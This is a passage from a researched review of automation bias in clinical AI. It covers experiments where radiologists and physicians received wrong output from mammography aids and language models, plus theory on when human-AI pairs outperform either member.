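Readers may also use prompts as a diagnosis, for example by cancelling a recall because no prompt appeared, although the procedure in the British trial did not allow this. Conversely, they may mistake a correct prompt for another false alarm when it appears among many obviously false ones.

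The third behaviour, a raised threshold, is harder to notice. A reader working alone might recall a woman for a moderately suspicious shadow, to be safe. With an aid available, the same reader may hold off to see whether a prompt appears.

Raising the threshold for recalling women without prompts can be reasonable. Suppose a clinic can manage 400 recalls per 10,000 women, and readers without an aid find 60 cancers among the women they recall. Prompts lead to 50 more recalls, including 8 cancers. To stay within the limit, readers stop recalling the 50 women without prompts whose images look least suspicious, 2 of whom have cancer. The clinic now finds 66 cancers with the same number of recalls, but it sends home 2 women with cancer whom it would have recalled before.

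Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" partly because it implies that the operator is at fault when the fault may lie in the tool. They also cite work suggesting that busy operators may knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save effort for other tasks. In their mammography study, errors associated with the aid occurred even among readers who said they mistrusted it. Some people leave more of the work to an aid because it is there, much as people make less effort in a group. Others rely on it when a case is very uncertain and they have no better information.

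Training readers to be vigilant may help those who trust the aid too much, but it does not remove false prompts, create more time or increase the number of women a clinic can recall. Alberdi and colleagues also think some of these mechanisms are part of how people normally respond to cues and alarms and so cannot be switched off.

Changing the procedure can fail for similar reasons. A hospital might have readers record a provisional decision before they see the prompts, to make them search the whole image. The extra step takes time, which could make the search worse. It also does little to lower a raised threshold, because a reader who knows that prompts are coming may already be less cautious when making the provisional decision. For the same reason, researchers who use the provisional decision to measure unaided performance may underestimate the aid's influence.

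The diagram includes causes that the other representations leave out. In the contingent-criterion model, for instance, a missing prompt changes the reader's threshold but not d′, so the model can represent a raised threshold but not a less thorough search. The diagram covers only omissions, and Alberdi and colleagues describe it as probably incomplete. It also contains no quantities, so a designer can use it to list possible problems with a new aid but not to predict which will cause the most missed cancers.

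### Changes in trust, workload and skill

Readers will not treat an aid in the same way on their first day with it as after several years. Most of these representations have a place where an analyst could enter such changes:

| Representation | Trust in the aid | Workload | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | Level of dependence | Basic error probability | Basic error probability |
| Contingent criterion | Distance between the two thresholds | d′ | d′ |
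| Belief updating | Weight given to the AI's prediction | Not included | Quality of the reader's own evidence, and calibration |
| Cause-effect chains | Leaving responsibility to the tool | Time pressure and overload, which reduce search | Confidence in one's own ability |

None of these representations, in the forms given here, includes a rule for how its values change with experience. Only the cause-effect chains show trust and workload as causes, and they do not show how quickly either takes effect. Alberdi and colleagues report that people's trust in a tool depends partly on the errors they have seen it make, and that their stated trust is a good predictor of how often they use it. Alberdi and colleagues also expect experienced users to trust prompts for some kinds of case and not for others, so a single value for trust may not be enough.

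Learning to use an aid well seems difficult even under good conditions. Bartlett and McCarley's participants found out after every trial whether they had been right, and they still moved their thresholds only half as far as they should have. A screening radiologist who wrongly clears a woman may not find out for years, if ever. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became faster as they got used to the experiment's software, but found no evidence that the quality of their diagnoses changed. The experiment was too short to show what happens over years of practice, when readers might also lose skills they no longer use.

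An analyst can still enter different values to see which change would matter most. For example, a person with a d′ of 2, as in the dot experiments, who moves the threshold half the ideal distance when the aid signals nothing detects about 63% of the signals that the aid misses. If d′ falls to 1.5 through loss of skill or a heavy workload, the figure drops to 54%. If the person instead trusts the aid enough to move the threshold the full distance, it drops to 37%, and if both happen, to 28%. The greater trust would improve the person's overall accuracy as long as d′ stayed at 2, so someone who monitored only overall accuracy would not notice that the person was catching fewer of the aid's misses.

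## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong output

Studying how clinicians respond to an aid's mistakes requires many cases on which the aid is wrong. The British trial of a detection aid included only 15 cancers that the aid got wrong. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore tested readers on a set of cases that the same aid had handled badly.

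### Cancers the aid left unmarked

The set contained 60 cases, half of them cancers. The aid had marked 10 of the 30 cancers in the right place. On another 11 it had marked only the wrong areas, and on the other 9 it had marked nothing. Twenty readers from the British trial judged the cases with the aid's output in view. Alberdi and colleagues did not tell them that the aid would miss two thirds of the cancers, compared with a quarter in the trial, and tried to keep them from noticing. For example, they kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the trial's sets.

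The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. The wrong output may have misled them, or these cancers may have been hard to see. To find out which, the researchers added a comparison they had not originally planned, in which 19 other readers judged the same cases without the aid.

| Cases | Correct decisions without aid | Correct decisions with aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 90% | 81% | −9 points |
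| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% | −13 points |
| Cancers left unmarked | 46% | 21% | −25 points |
| Healthy, with marks | 87% | 92% | +5 points |
| Healthy, without marks | 88% | 94% | +6 points |

The unaided readers recalled 90% of the cancers that the aid had marked correctly and 46% of those it had left unmarked. Because they never saw the aid's output, shared difficulty alone produced this 44-point gap. Among the readers who saw the output, the gap was 60 points (81% and 21%). Most of that gap would have existed without the aid's influence, but someone who had only the aided readers' results might attribute all of it to the aid.

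The aid's influence may explain the other 16 points, but the two groups of readers may also have differed. The researchers decided on the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with the aid recalled fewer cancers of every kind, even those it had marked correctly, where it should have helped. That 9-point difference was not statistically significant, but it could mean that this group was more reluctant to recall women in general.

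For correctly marked cancers, the odds of a recall were about half as high among readers with the aid as among those without it. If this was because the readers with the aid were generally more reluctant to recall patients, and that reluctance applied equally to unmarked cancers, they would have recalled roughly 29% of the unmarked cancers even without the aid, compared with the other group's 46%. They actually recalled 21%, so the aid's influence would account for only about 8 of the 25 percentage points between the groups. The true figure is probably higher, because the two groups had similar experience and qualifications.

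The readers with the aid also cleared more healthy women. Across the whole set, d′ was about 1.6 in both groups, so the groups were about equally good at telling cancers from healthy cases, but readers with the aid needed more suspicion before recalling anyone. The absence of marks could have this effect by reassuring readers.

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their comments to class six cancers as probably invisible on the X-rays. Four of those were among the nine unmarked cancers. With those four excluded, readers recalled 54% of unmarked cancers unaided and 33% with the aid, so the gaps shrink to 36 and 48 points. The difference between the groups was still highly statistically significant, but the unmarked figures now depend on five cancers, and testing more readers on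 the same five would not show whether those cancers are typical.

Many readers did not notice how poorly the aid performed. Of the ten who returned the final questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the British trial. Five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

### A trial with no average effect

The British trial had found no significant effect of the aid on sensitivity or specificity. But when Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's decisions on the same case with and without the aid, about 28% of the pairs differed. Much of this could be ordinary inconsistency, since experts often change their minds on a second look. However, readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the aid systematically moved towards not recalling her when they had it.

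Povyakalo and colleagues looked for effects that might not show up in the average. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of unaided readers who missed it. They measured a reader's ability to tell women with cancer from healthy women as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled. This score is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. They used these two quantities to estimate the probability that a given reader would recall a given cancer with and without the aid, and took the difference as the aid's estimated effect.

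With the aid, the 44 less discriminating readers were correct on the easier cancers 1.6 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most discriminating were correct on the harder ones 14.5 points less often (3.4 to 25.7). That is roughly 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980 and 13 fewer out of 90, so the overall average would change very little.

Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the loss among the six best readers is the less certain of the two results. The researchers selected these readers by their unaided scores, which partly reflect luck, and then compared those same scores with the aided ones. Unaided, the six recalled 40.4% of the harder cancers and the other readers recalled 29.3%. If this 11-point advantage were pure luck, it would tend to disappear on a second reading even without the aid, and would explain most of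 the 14.5 points lost. Povyakalo and colleagues discount this explanation because readers' ability to discriminate was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), so the lack of significance is only weak reassurance.

It is also uncertain whether wrong output caused the loss. The aid correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, where the best readers did worse with it. Yet when the researchers looked separately at all the cancers the aid got wrong, they found no significant effect on these readers. The analysis is a good reason to check new trials for opposite effects in different groups, but it does not establish that aids harm the best readers.

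### Invented errors in suggested categories

In several later experiments, researchers invented the errors so they could decide how often the advice was wrong and on which cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

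| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error of commission that could lead to unnecessary tests.

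Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with radiologists working without AI. The gap therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by about 30 percentage points if they would have graded half the mammograms correctly alone, and by about 55 points if they would have graded 75% correctly.

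Explaining the suggestions or warning clinicians about AI may not be enough to stop them from following wrong suggestions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms with a suggested category for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. In one experiment, some radiologists could also see a heatmap of the suspicious areas, and others could see both the heatmap and numerical details of the case. In another, some first watched a video about what AI can do, its pitfalls, or both. The radiologists tended to follow right and wrong suggestions alike, and neither the explanations nor the videos changed this much.

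Heatmaps helped more in a smaller study. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. When radiologists saw an altered recommendation after making their own first assessment, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (34%) without heatmaps and 31 of 180 (17%) with them. When they saw the recommendation first, heatmaps also cut their wrong answers by about half.

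The heatmaps may have worked partly because the errors were artificial. Each heatmap came from the AI's own analysis of the image, but the recommendation beside it had been changed by hand, so the two may have visibly disagreed. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken analysis and may make the mistake more convincing. The radiologists also saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, after reading the same mammograms twice.

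### Real errors by a commercial AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest modern counterpart to the 2004 experiment. Ten readers from the UK's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked. The same people read in both rounds, so differences between two groups of readers cannot explain the results.

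On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader therefore recalled five or six of these women instead of about ten.

For the 14 healthy women, by contrast, readers did better with AI. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of them without AI and 39% with it, even though the AI had marked something suspicious on every one of these mammograms. The low rate without AI shows that these cases were evidently difficult for readers as well as for the AI, so shared difficulty can lead both to raise false alarms on the same cases, as well as to miss the same cancers.

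The scores shown with the marks may explain why false marks did not lead to more recalls. The product displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, and two did with it. A reader may take a score of 10 to mean that nothing is wrong, although any mark on a healthy woman's images counted as a false alarm in the study. With a higher cut-off for display, the same output would have counted as correct.

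Readers recalled fewer women in both difficult groups, as they had in the 2004 experiment. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports the same combination in another set with many cancers, where AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. One possible reason is that readers become stricter about whom they recall whenever they have an aid. In the study by Taib and colleagues, everyone read without AI first, so readers might also have become stricter because they were seeing the set a second time.

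Eye tracking gives some evidence against this last explanation. With the AI, readers looked at fewer places per second on the cancers it had missed (0.44 instead of 0.47), which the researchers interpret as a less thorough search. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes them as saying that correct AI output did not change how readers looked at the images. A general change between rounds should have affected those cases too. But the differences were small, and the set included only six healthy women whose images the AI had correctly left unmarked.

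### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether doctors who have learned about language models' weaknesses can resist bad advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

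The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received graded the answers, including the evidence given for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

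| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the physicians' first choice in those cases was correct about 29 percentage points less often, or about 37 points with the researchers' adjustment. The effect on participants who read the advice may have been larger, because consulting the model was optional and only about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

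This experiment isolates the influence of wrong advice better than the mammography studies do. Both groups diagnosed the same cases, so case difficulty cannot explain the difference between them. In the sequential model, that difference estimates the coherence index t(x) with shared difficulty removed.

It still does not show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone, because every participant had access to the model. If physicians without the model would have named the correct diagnosis 76% of the time, then the group with flawed advice did no worse overall than unaided physicians would have, though good advice on three cases could have hidden harm on the other three. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians in another randomised trial scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which suggests that access to a model does not always raise scores much. That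 trial used different cases and physicians, so its figures cannot show how unaided physicians would have done here.

The study also cannot show that the training failed, because it had no untrained group. Trained physicians may have resisted more errors than untrained ones would have. However, the errors still had a substantial effect on physicians who had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore the model. Current models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, so physicians will see wrong advice less often, but an experiment with inserted errors cannot show whether physicians will also be better at spotting it.

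### Experiments that found little or no harm

Few experiments report how clinicians did both with and without the aid on the kinds of cases it got wrong. The table compares four that do, including the study of voice disorders by Hou and colleagues. The figures for the British trial and the 2004 experiment cover every cancer the aid failed to mark correctly, whether or not it marked something else.

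| Experiment | Clinicians right without aid | Clinicians right with wrong output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British trial, 15 cancers | 43% | 41% | −2 points |
| Hou and colleagues, voice disorders | 39% | 30% | −9 points |
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004), 20 cancers | 57% | 39% | −18 points |
| Taib and colleagues, 14 cancers | 71% | 39% | −32 points |

The British trial deserves particular weight because the same 50 readers judged every case with and without the aid, in an order randomised for each reader. It suggests that wrong output from a detection aid can have almost no effect on average. But most of the aid's failures in that trial left at least one mark on the images, and only three to six of the 60 cancers had no marks. In the 2004 experiment, readers lost 13 points on cancers with marks in the wrong place and 25 on those with no marks. Even a misplaced mark may keep the reader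 from judging the images clear.

Experiments that do not specifically select cases where the aid fails often find an overall benefit. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, 75 of them with cancer, and were more accurate on average with AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the 12 readers' sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, with no significant difference in reading time. This is good evidence that the tool did not lower these readers' average accuracy. But if the tool missed only a few of the cancers, readers could have done much worse on those cases with AI than without it, and the average would have changed little.

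The form of the advice may also matter. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment outside medicine in which people answered the questions on which a language model was least confident. They saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions the model had got wrong, people's accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with this help than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing two answers may encourage people to choose for themselves, and the second answer may sometimes have been right. However, people working alone answered only 28% of these low-confidence questions correctly, so there were few correct answers that bad advice could have changed. The participants were also recruited from an online platform and were not clinicians, so the experiment could not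 show whether professionals keep or abandon their own judgement when given such advice.

### Agreement in routine practice

Hospitals cannot give clinicians wrong output on purpose, but they can record how often clinicians agree with an aid. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, examined this agreement in the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. They studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists interpreted in one US hospital system, before and after it introduced an AI tool. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and showed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area.

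Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of positive results in the first year but only 12% in the second, and the rate was stable after that. Radiologists and an accurate tool will usually agree even if they reach their answers separately, because both are usually right. These figures alone therefore do not show that the radiologists had come to rely on the tool too much.

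A hypothetical example shows how little we can learn from agreement rates. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 scans show a clot. The AI detects 90% of the clots and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other scans. One radiologist never sees the AI's answers, while a second sees them and adopts the AI's answer in 44% of the cases where the second radiologist and the AI would have disagreed. Apart from this copying, assume the radiologists' errors are independent of the AI's among scans with a clot and among scans without one.

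| | Never sees the AI | Sees and sometimes copies the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clots detected working alone | 94% | 80% |
| False alarms working alone | 1% | 4% |
| Agreement when the AI reports a clot | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement when the AI reports no clot | 97% | 97% |
| Of the 150 clots the AI misses, number the radiologist reports | 141 | 67 |

Both radiologists agree with the AI as often as those in the real hospital system did, to the nearest percentage point, but the first catches more than twice as many of the AI's misses as the second. A hospital could not distinguish the two using agreement rates alone.

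The fall in rejected alerts is equally hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that radiologists may have learned from experience that the alerts were usually right, or may have begun to defer to the tool. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know which alerts were correct, but the diagnosis in the hospital's records is the radiologist's own.

Follow-up scans only partly resolve whether the radiologist or the tool was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not detected and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the tool both reported no clot on 54% of the later scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had such a scan, and doctors presumably had a reason for ordering it, so these patients may not be typical.

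The radiologists also differed greatly in how many of the tool's positive results they accepted, from half to nearly all, even after years of use. If their patients were similar, some radiologists must have been responding to the alerts much better than others, but the agreement rates do not show which. Researchers could measure the tool's influence by hiding its output for a random sample of scans and comparing the radiologists' reports with and without it.

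### Do experiments exaggerate the harm?

One objection to these experiments is that the aids are wrong far too often. The aid missed 67% of the cancers in the 2004 set and 35% in the set that Taib and colleagues used, and Pesapane's team altered 30% of the recommendations. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the team does not regard its results as an estimate of how often such bias occurs in real screening.

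The objection is right about the total harm. Suppose wrong output lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 points, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. If an aid missed 35% of 80 cancers, readers would miss about nine that they would have found alone. To make up for this, the aid would have to raise their sensitivity on the other 52 cancers by 17 points. If it missed 10%, readers would miss between two and three that they would have found alone, and a gain of less than 4 points on the other 72 would make up for those.

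But a high error rate could also make each error less harmful than it would be in a clinic, because readers who notice that an aid is often wrong should rely on it less. The results so far show no simple relationship between the aid's failure rate and the harm from each failure. The loss on the aid's failures was 2 points in the British trial, where the aid failed on a quarter of the cancers. It was 32 points in a study where the aid failed on 35%, and 18 points in one where it failed on two thirds. The tools and readers differed too much to draw a firmer conclusion.

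An error can also do more harm when readers already trust the aid. The readers in the 2004 experiment knew the aid from a trial in which it had performed much better, and nobody told them that it now performed worse. Something similar could happen in a clinic. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance might overlook a change in the aid's performance after a software update.

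Artificial sets also contain a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the study radiologists working without AI had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screening readers, so they did not behave as in ordinary screening. Alberdi and colleagues point out that the excess of cancers cannot explain the difference between their two groups, because both read the same set. It could still change the size of the effect, because readers in ordinary screening need more suspicion before recalling anyone, and a missing mark might change a different number of doubtful cases from recall to no recall.

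Researchers who invent errors may place them on cases where a real aid would rarely fail. Clinicians can easily reject wrong advice about an obvious case, so these experiments could underestimate the influence of real errors, which occur more often on difficult cases. They could also overestimate it if the invented errors are unusually plausible. The experiments on cancers that real products missed avoid these problems, but they are small, and their cases were selected because the product had failed.

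Results from live screening suggest that any harm from AI errors does not usually outweigh the benefit of AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with the same specificity and no sign of an increase in interval cancers. Interval cancers should have become more common if the AI's errors had caused radiologists to miss many more cancers and nothing had compensated for this. But the trial measured the combined effect of help and harm, so it cannot show how many women with cancer a radiologist would have recalled if the AI had not rated their images as unsuspicious.

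Radiologists in practice may also follow AI too little. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women in which both radiologists and an AI could flag a mammogram for discussion. Radiologists recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the first group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the second. The radiologists may therefore have dismissed some correct alerts, which the researchers planned to check by counting interval cancers among the women who were not recalled.

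## Conditions for the pair to outperform both members

An aid can make people more accurate even when the aid alone is more accurate than the pair, as in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiment. Researchers call the improvement over the unaided person "human augmentation". Synergy is a stricter standard that requires the pair to be more accurate than both the clinician alone and the aid alone.

To test for synergy, researchers need results for the clinician, the aid and the pair on the same kind of cases. Some aids, including the older detection aids, make no decision that researchers could compare with the clinician's. Overall accuracy can also rise while the pair misses more cancers. If an aid leads readers to clear 100 more healthy women but miss 10 more cancers, the pair makes 90 fewer errors, yet few screening programmes would want it. Researchers testing for synergy in screening therefore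 have to compare missed cancers and false recalls separately, or use d′.

### The best possible combination

Signal detection theory shows how much two opinions could achieve together. Suppose a reader and an aid each form an impression of how suspicious an image looks, and both have the same d′. Let r be the correlation between their impressions among women with the same true status, cancer or no cancer. Averaging the two impressions leaves the gap between cancers and healthy cases unchanged, but some of the random variation cancels out. Its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √((1 + r)/2), so

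combined d′ = d′ × √(2/(1 + r))

No other way of combining two equally good impressions does better in this model. The table starts from a d′ of 1.5 and assumes that half the cases are cancers and that both kinds of error matter equally.

| | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Either party alone | 1.50 | 77% |
| Both, r = 0 | 2.12 | 86% |
| Both, r = 0.5 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Both, r = 0.8 | 1.58 | 79% |

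Here r is the correlation between the clinician's and the AI's impressions, and φ is the correlation between their right and wrong answers, which is usually smaller. In this example, an r of 0.5 produces a φ of about 0.3, roughly the value found for one physician and one language model. At that level of correlation, even combining the two perfectly adds only three or four percentage points of accuracy.

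The gain shrinks further when one party is better than the other. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, give a more general formula, which for a yes-or-no decision amounts to

combined d′ = √[(h² + m² − 2rhm) / (1 − r²)]

where h is the human's d′ and m the machine's. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the reader 1.5, the ideal combination reaches 2.5 when r is 0 and 2.08 when r is 0.5. When r is 0.75 it is exactly 2, so the reader adds nothing. That value of r is the ratio of the weaker d′ to the stronger. Steyvers and colleagues show that more correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while r is below this ratio. Above it, the ideal combiner would use the weaker opinion in reverse, as a measure of the shared noise to subtract from the stronger one. A computer program could do that, but it is hard to imagine a clinician doing it.

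Steyvers and colleagues tested their model on 4,800 distorted photographs, which 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted into 16 categories. The people never saw the networks' answers, and a program combined both sets of answers afterwards. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, but about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. For two parties that each have a d′ of 1.5, the formula gives a combined d′ of 1.79 when the correlation is 0.4 and 1.63 when it is 0.7.

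That study compared mixed pairs of a person and a network with pairs of two people and pairs of two networks, which is not the test for synergy. The mixed pair beat both other kinds only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. The model predicts that it would do so over a wider, but still limited, range of accuracy differences if the correlation were zero.

The program also needed more information than the two answers. On the most distorted photographs, it was right 64% of the time when given only the category each party had chosen, and 75% of the time when it was also given each party's confidence and had learned which categories each tended to confuse. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same model to people and language models, again estimating their correlation from data.

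### Why good confidence estimates are not enough

A clinician who sees an AI's probability for a new patient usually has no record of how their own judgements relate to the AI's. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) examine what can be guaranteed without one. They assume that the clinician and the AI are both calibrated, meaning that when either gives patients an 80% chance of disease, 80% of those patients have it. They consider every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident party.

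Peng and colleagues consider a modest requirement that a rule never do worse than the less accurate party, whatever the patient population. They prove that a rule can meet this requirement only by always following the same party, except in cases where another party is completely certain.

Two hypothetical clinics with 150 patients each show why.

| Clinician's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Ill in clinic A | Ill in clinic B |
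|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40% | 40% | 30 | 20 | 0 |

In both clinics, the clinician and the AI are calibrated, give the same estimates equally often, and each correctly classify 110 patients (73%) if they call everyone above 50% ill. If each clinic averages the two estimates, everyone on whom the parties disagree gets 60% and counts as ill. This correctly classifies 130 patients in clinic B (87%) but only 90 in clinic A (60%), fewer than either party alone. To learn which situation it was in, a clinic would have to find out what happened to the patients on whom the parties disagreed, because the parties' separate records would look the same in both cases.

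The pair can therefore outperform both members, as in clinic B, but no fixed rule of this kind can guarantee it everywhere. According to Peng and colleagues, independent predictions help other methods succeed, as does knowledge of how the parties' predictions and the outcomes vary together. The exception for certainty suggests a cautious arrangement in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes, but this is safe only if certain predictions are never wrong. The theorem does not cover a clinician who looks at the image again after a disagreement, because that clinician is using more than two numbers.

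Xu and colleagues found the same problem with general questions outside medicine. A language model alone answered 68.9% correctly, and people correctly answered another 8.9% that the model got wrong, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have produced a score of about 78%. A program that chose according to confidence scored 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little use for identifying the questions on which people could help.

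### Counting who was right in each disagreement

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) focus their analysis on disagreements. For a yes-or-no question, they record whether the clinician's first answer, the aid's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. One of their examples is a study in which 12 radiologists classified 120 knee MRI scans, first alone and then with an aid's answer.

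| First answer | Aid | Final decision | What the radiologist did | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a shared right answer | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer against the aid | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed wrong advice | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Followed right advice | 46 |
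| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer against the aid | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Abandoned a shared wrong answer | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared wrong answer | 82 |

Campagner and colleagues prove that, if clinicians never change an answer the aid agrees with, the pair outperforms both members exactly when two conditions hold. Clinicians who keep their answer when the aid disagrees must be right more often than wrong ("human correction"), and so must clinicians who switch to the aid's answer ("algorithmic correction").

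The proof mostly consists of counting decisions. If the pair always keeps an answer that the clinician and the aid share, its decisions differ from the aid's only where the clinician overruled the aid. Each overruling that corrects an error gives the pair one more correct decision than the aid, and each that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one gives it one fewer. Counting the cases where the clinician switched to the aid's answer compares the pair with the clinician alone in the same way. The theorem shows which decisions to count, but it doesn't explain why clinicians overrule an aid wisely in one study and badly in another.

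In the knee study, the pair was right in 1,196 of 1,548 judgements (77%), slightly ahead of the radiologists alone (76%) but behind the aid, which was right in 1,242 (80%). At least one party had been right in 95% of the judgements. When the radiologists disagreed with the aid and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, which put the pair 36 correct answers behind the aid. The few departures from shared answers lost another 10. Switching to the aid's answer helped overall, with 46 switches right and 21 wrong.

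A pair can do worse than the aid alone even if the clinician accepts right advice, and rejects wrong advice, more often than not. Suppose a clinician and an aid disagree on 130 patients, and the aid is correct for 100 of them. The clinician accepts 60 of the 100 right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The pair is then correct for 80 patients, whereas the aid alone would have been correct for 100.

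### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven sets of results. In each, clinicians answered first, saw the aid's answer and then made a final decision. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published counts. "Joint errors" is the number of cases where the clinician's first answer and the aid's answer were both wrong, divided by the number expected if their errors were independent. The final column gives the share of disagreements in which the more accurate party was right.

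| Study | Clinicians alone | Aid alone | Pair | Joint errors | Disagreements settled correctly | Better party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 1.0 | 86% | 52% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 1.6 | 58% | 55% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 2.1 | 69% | 58% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 1.1 | 49% | 56% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.6 | 55% | 68% |
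| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 1.6 | 52% | 68% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 2.4 | 56% | 57% |

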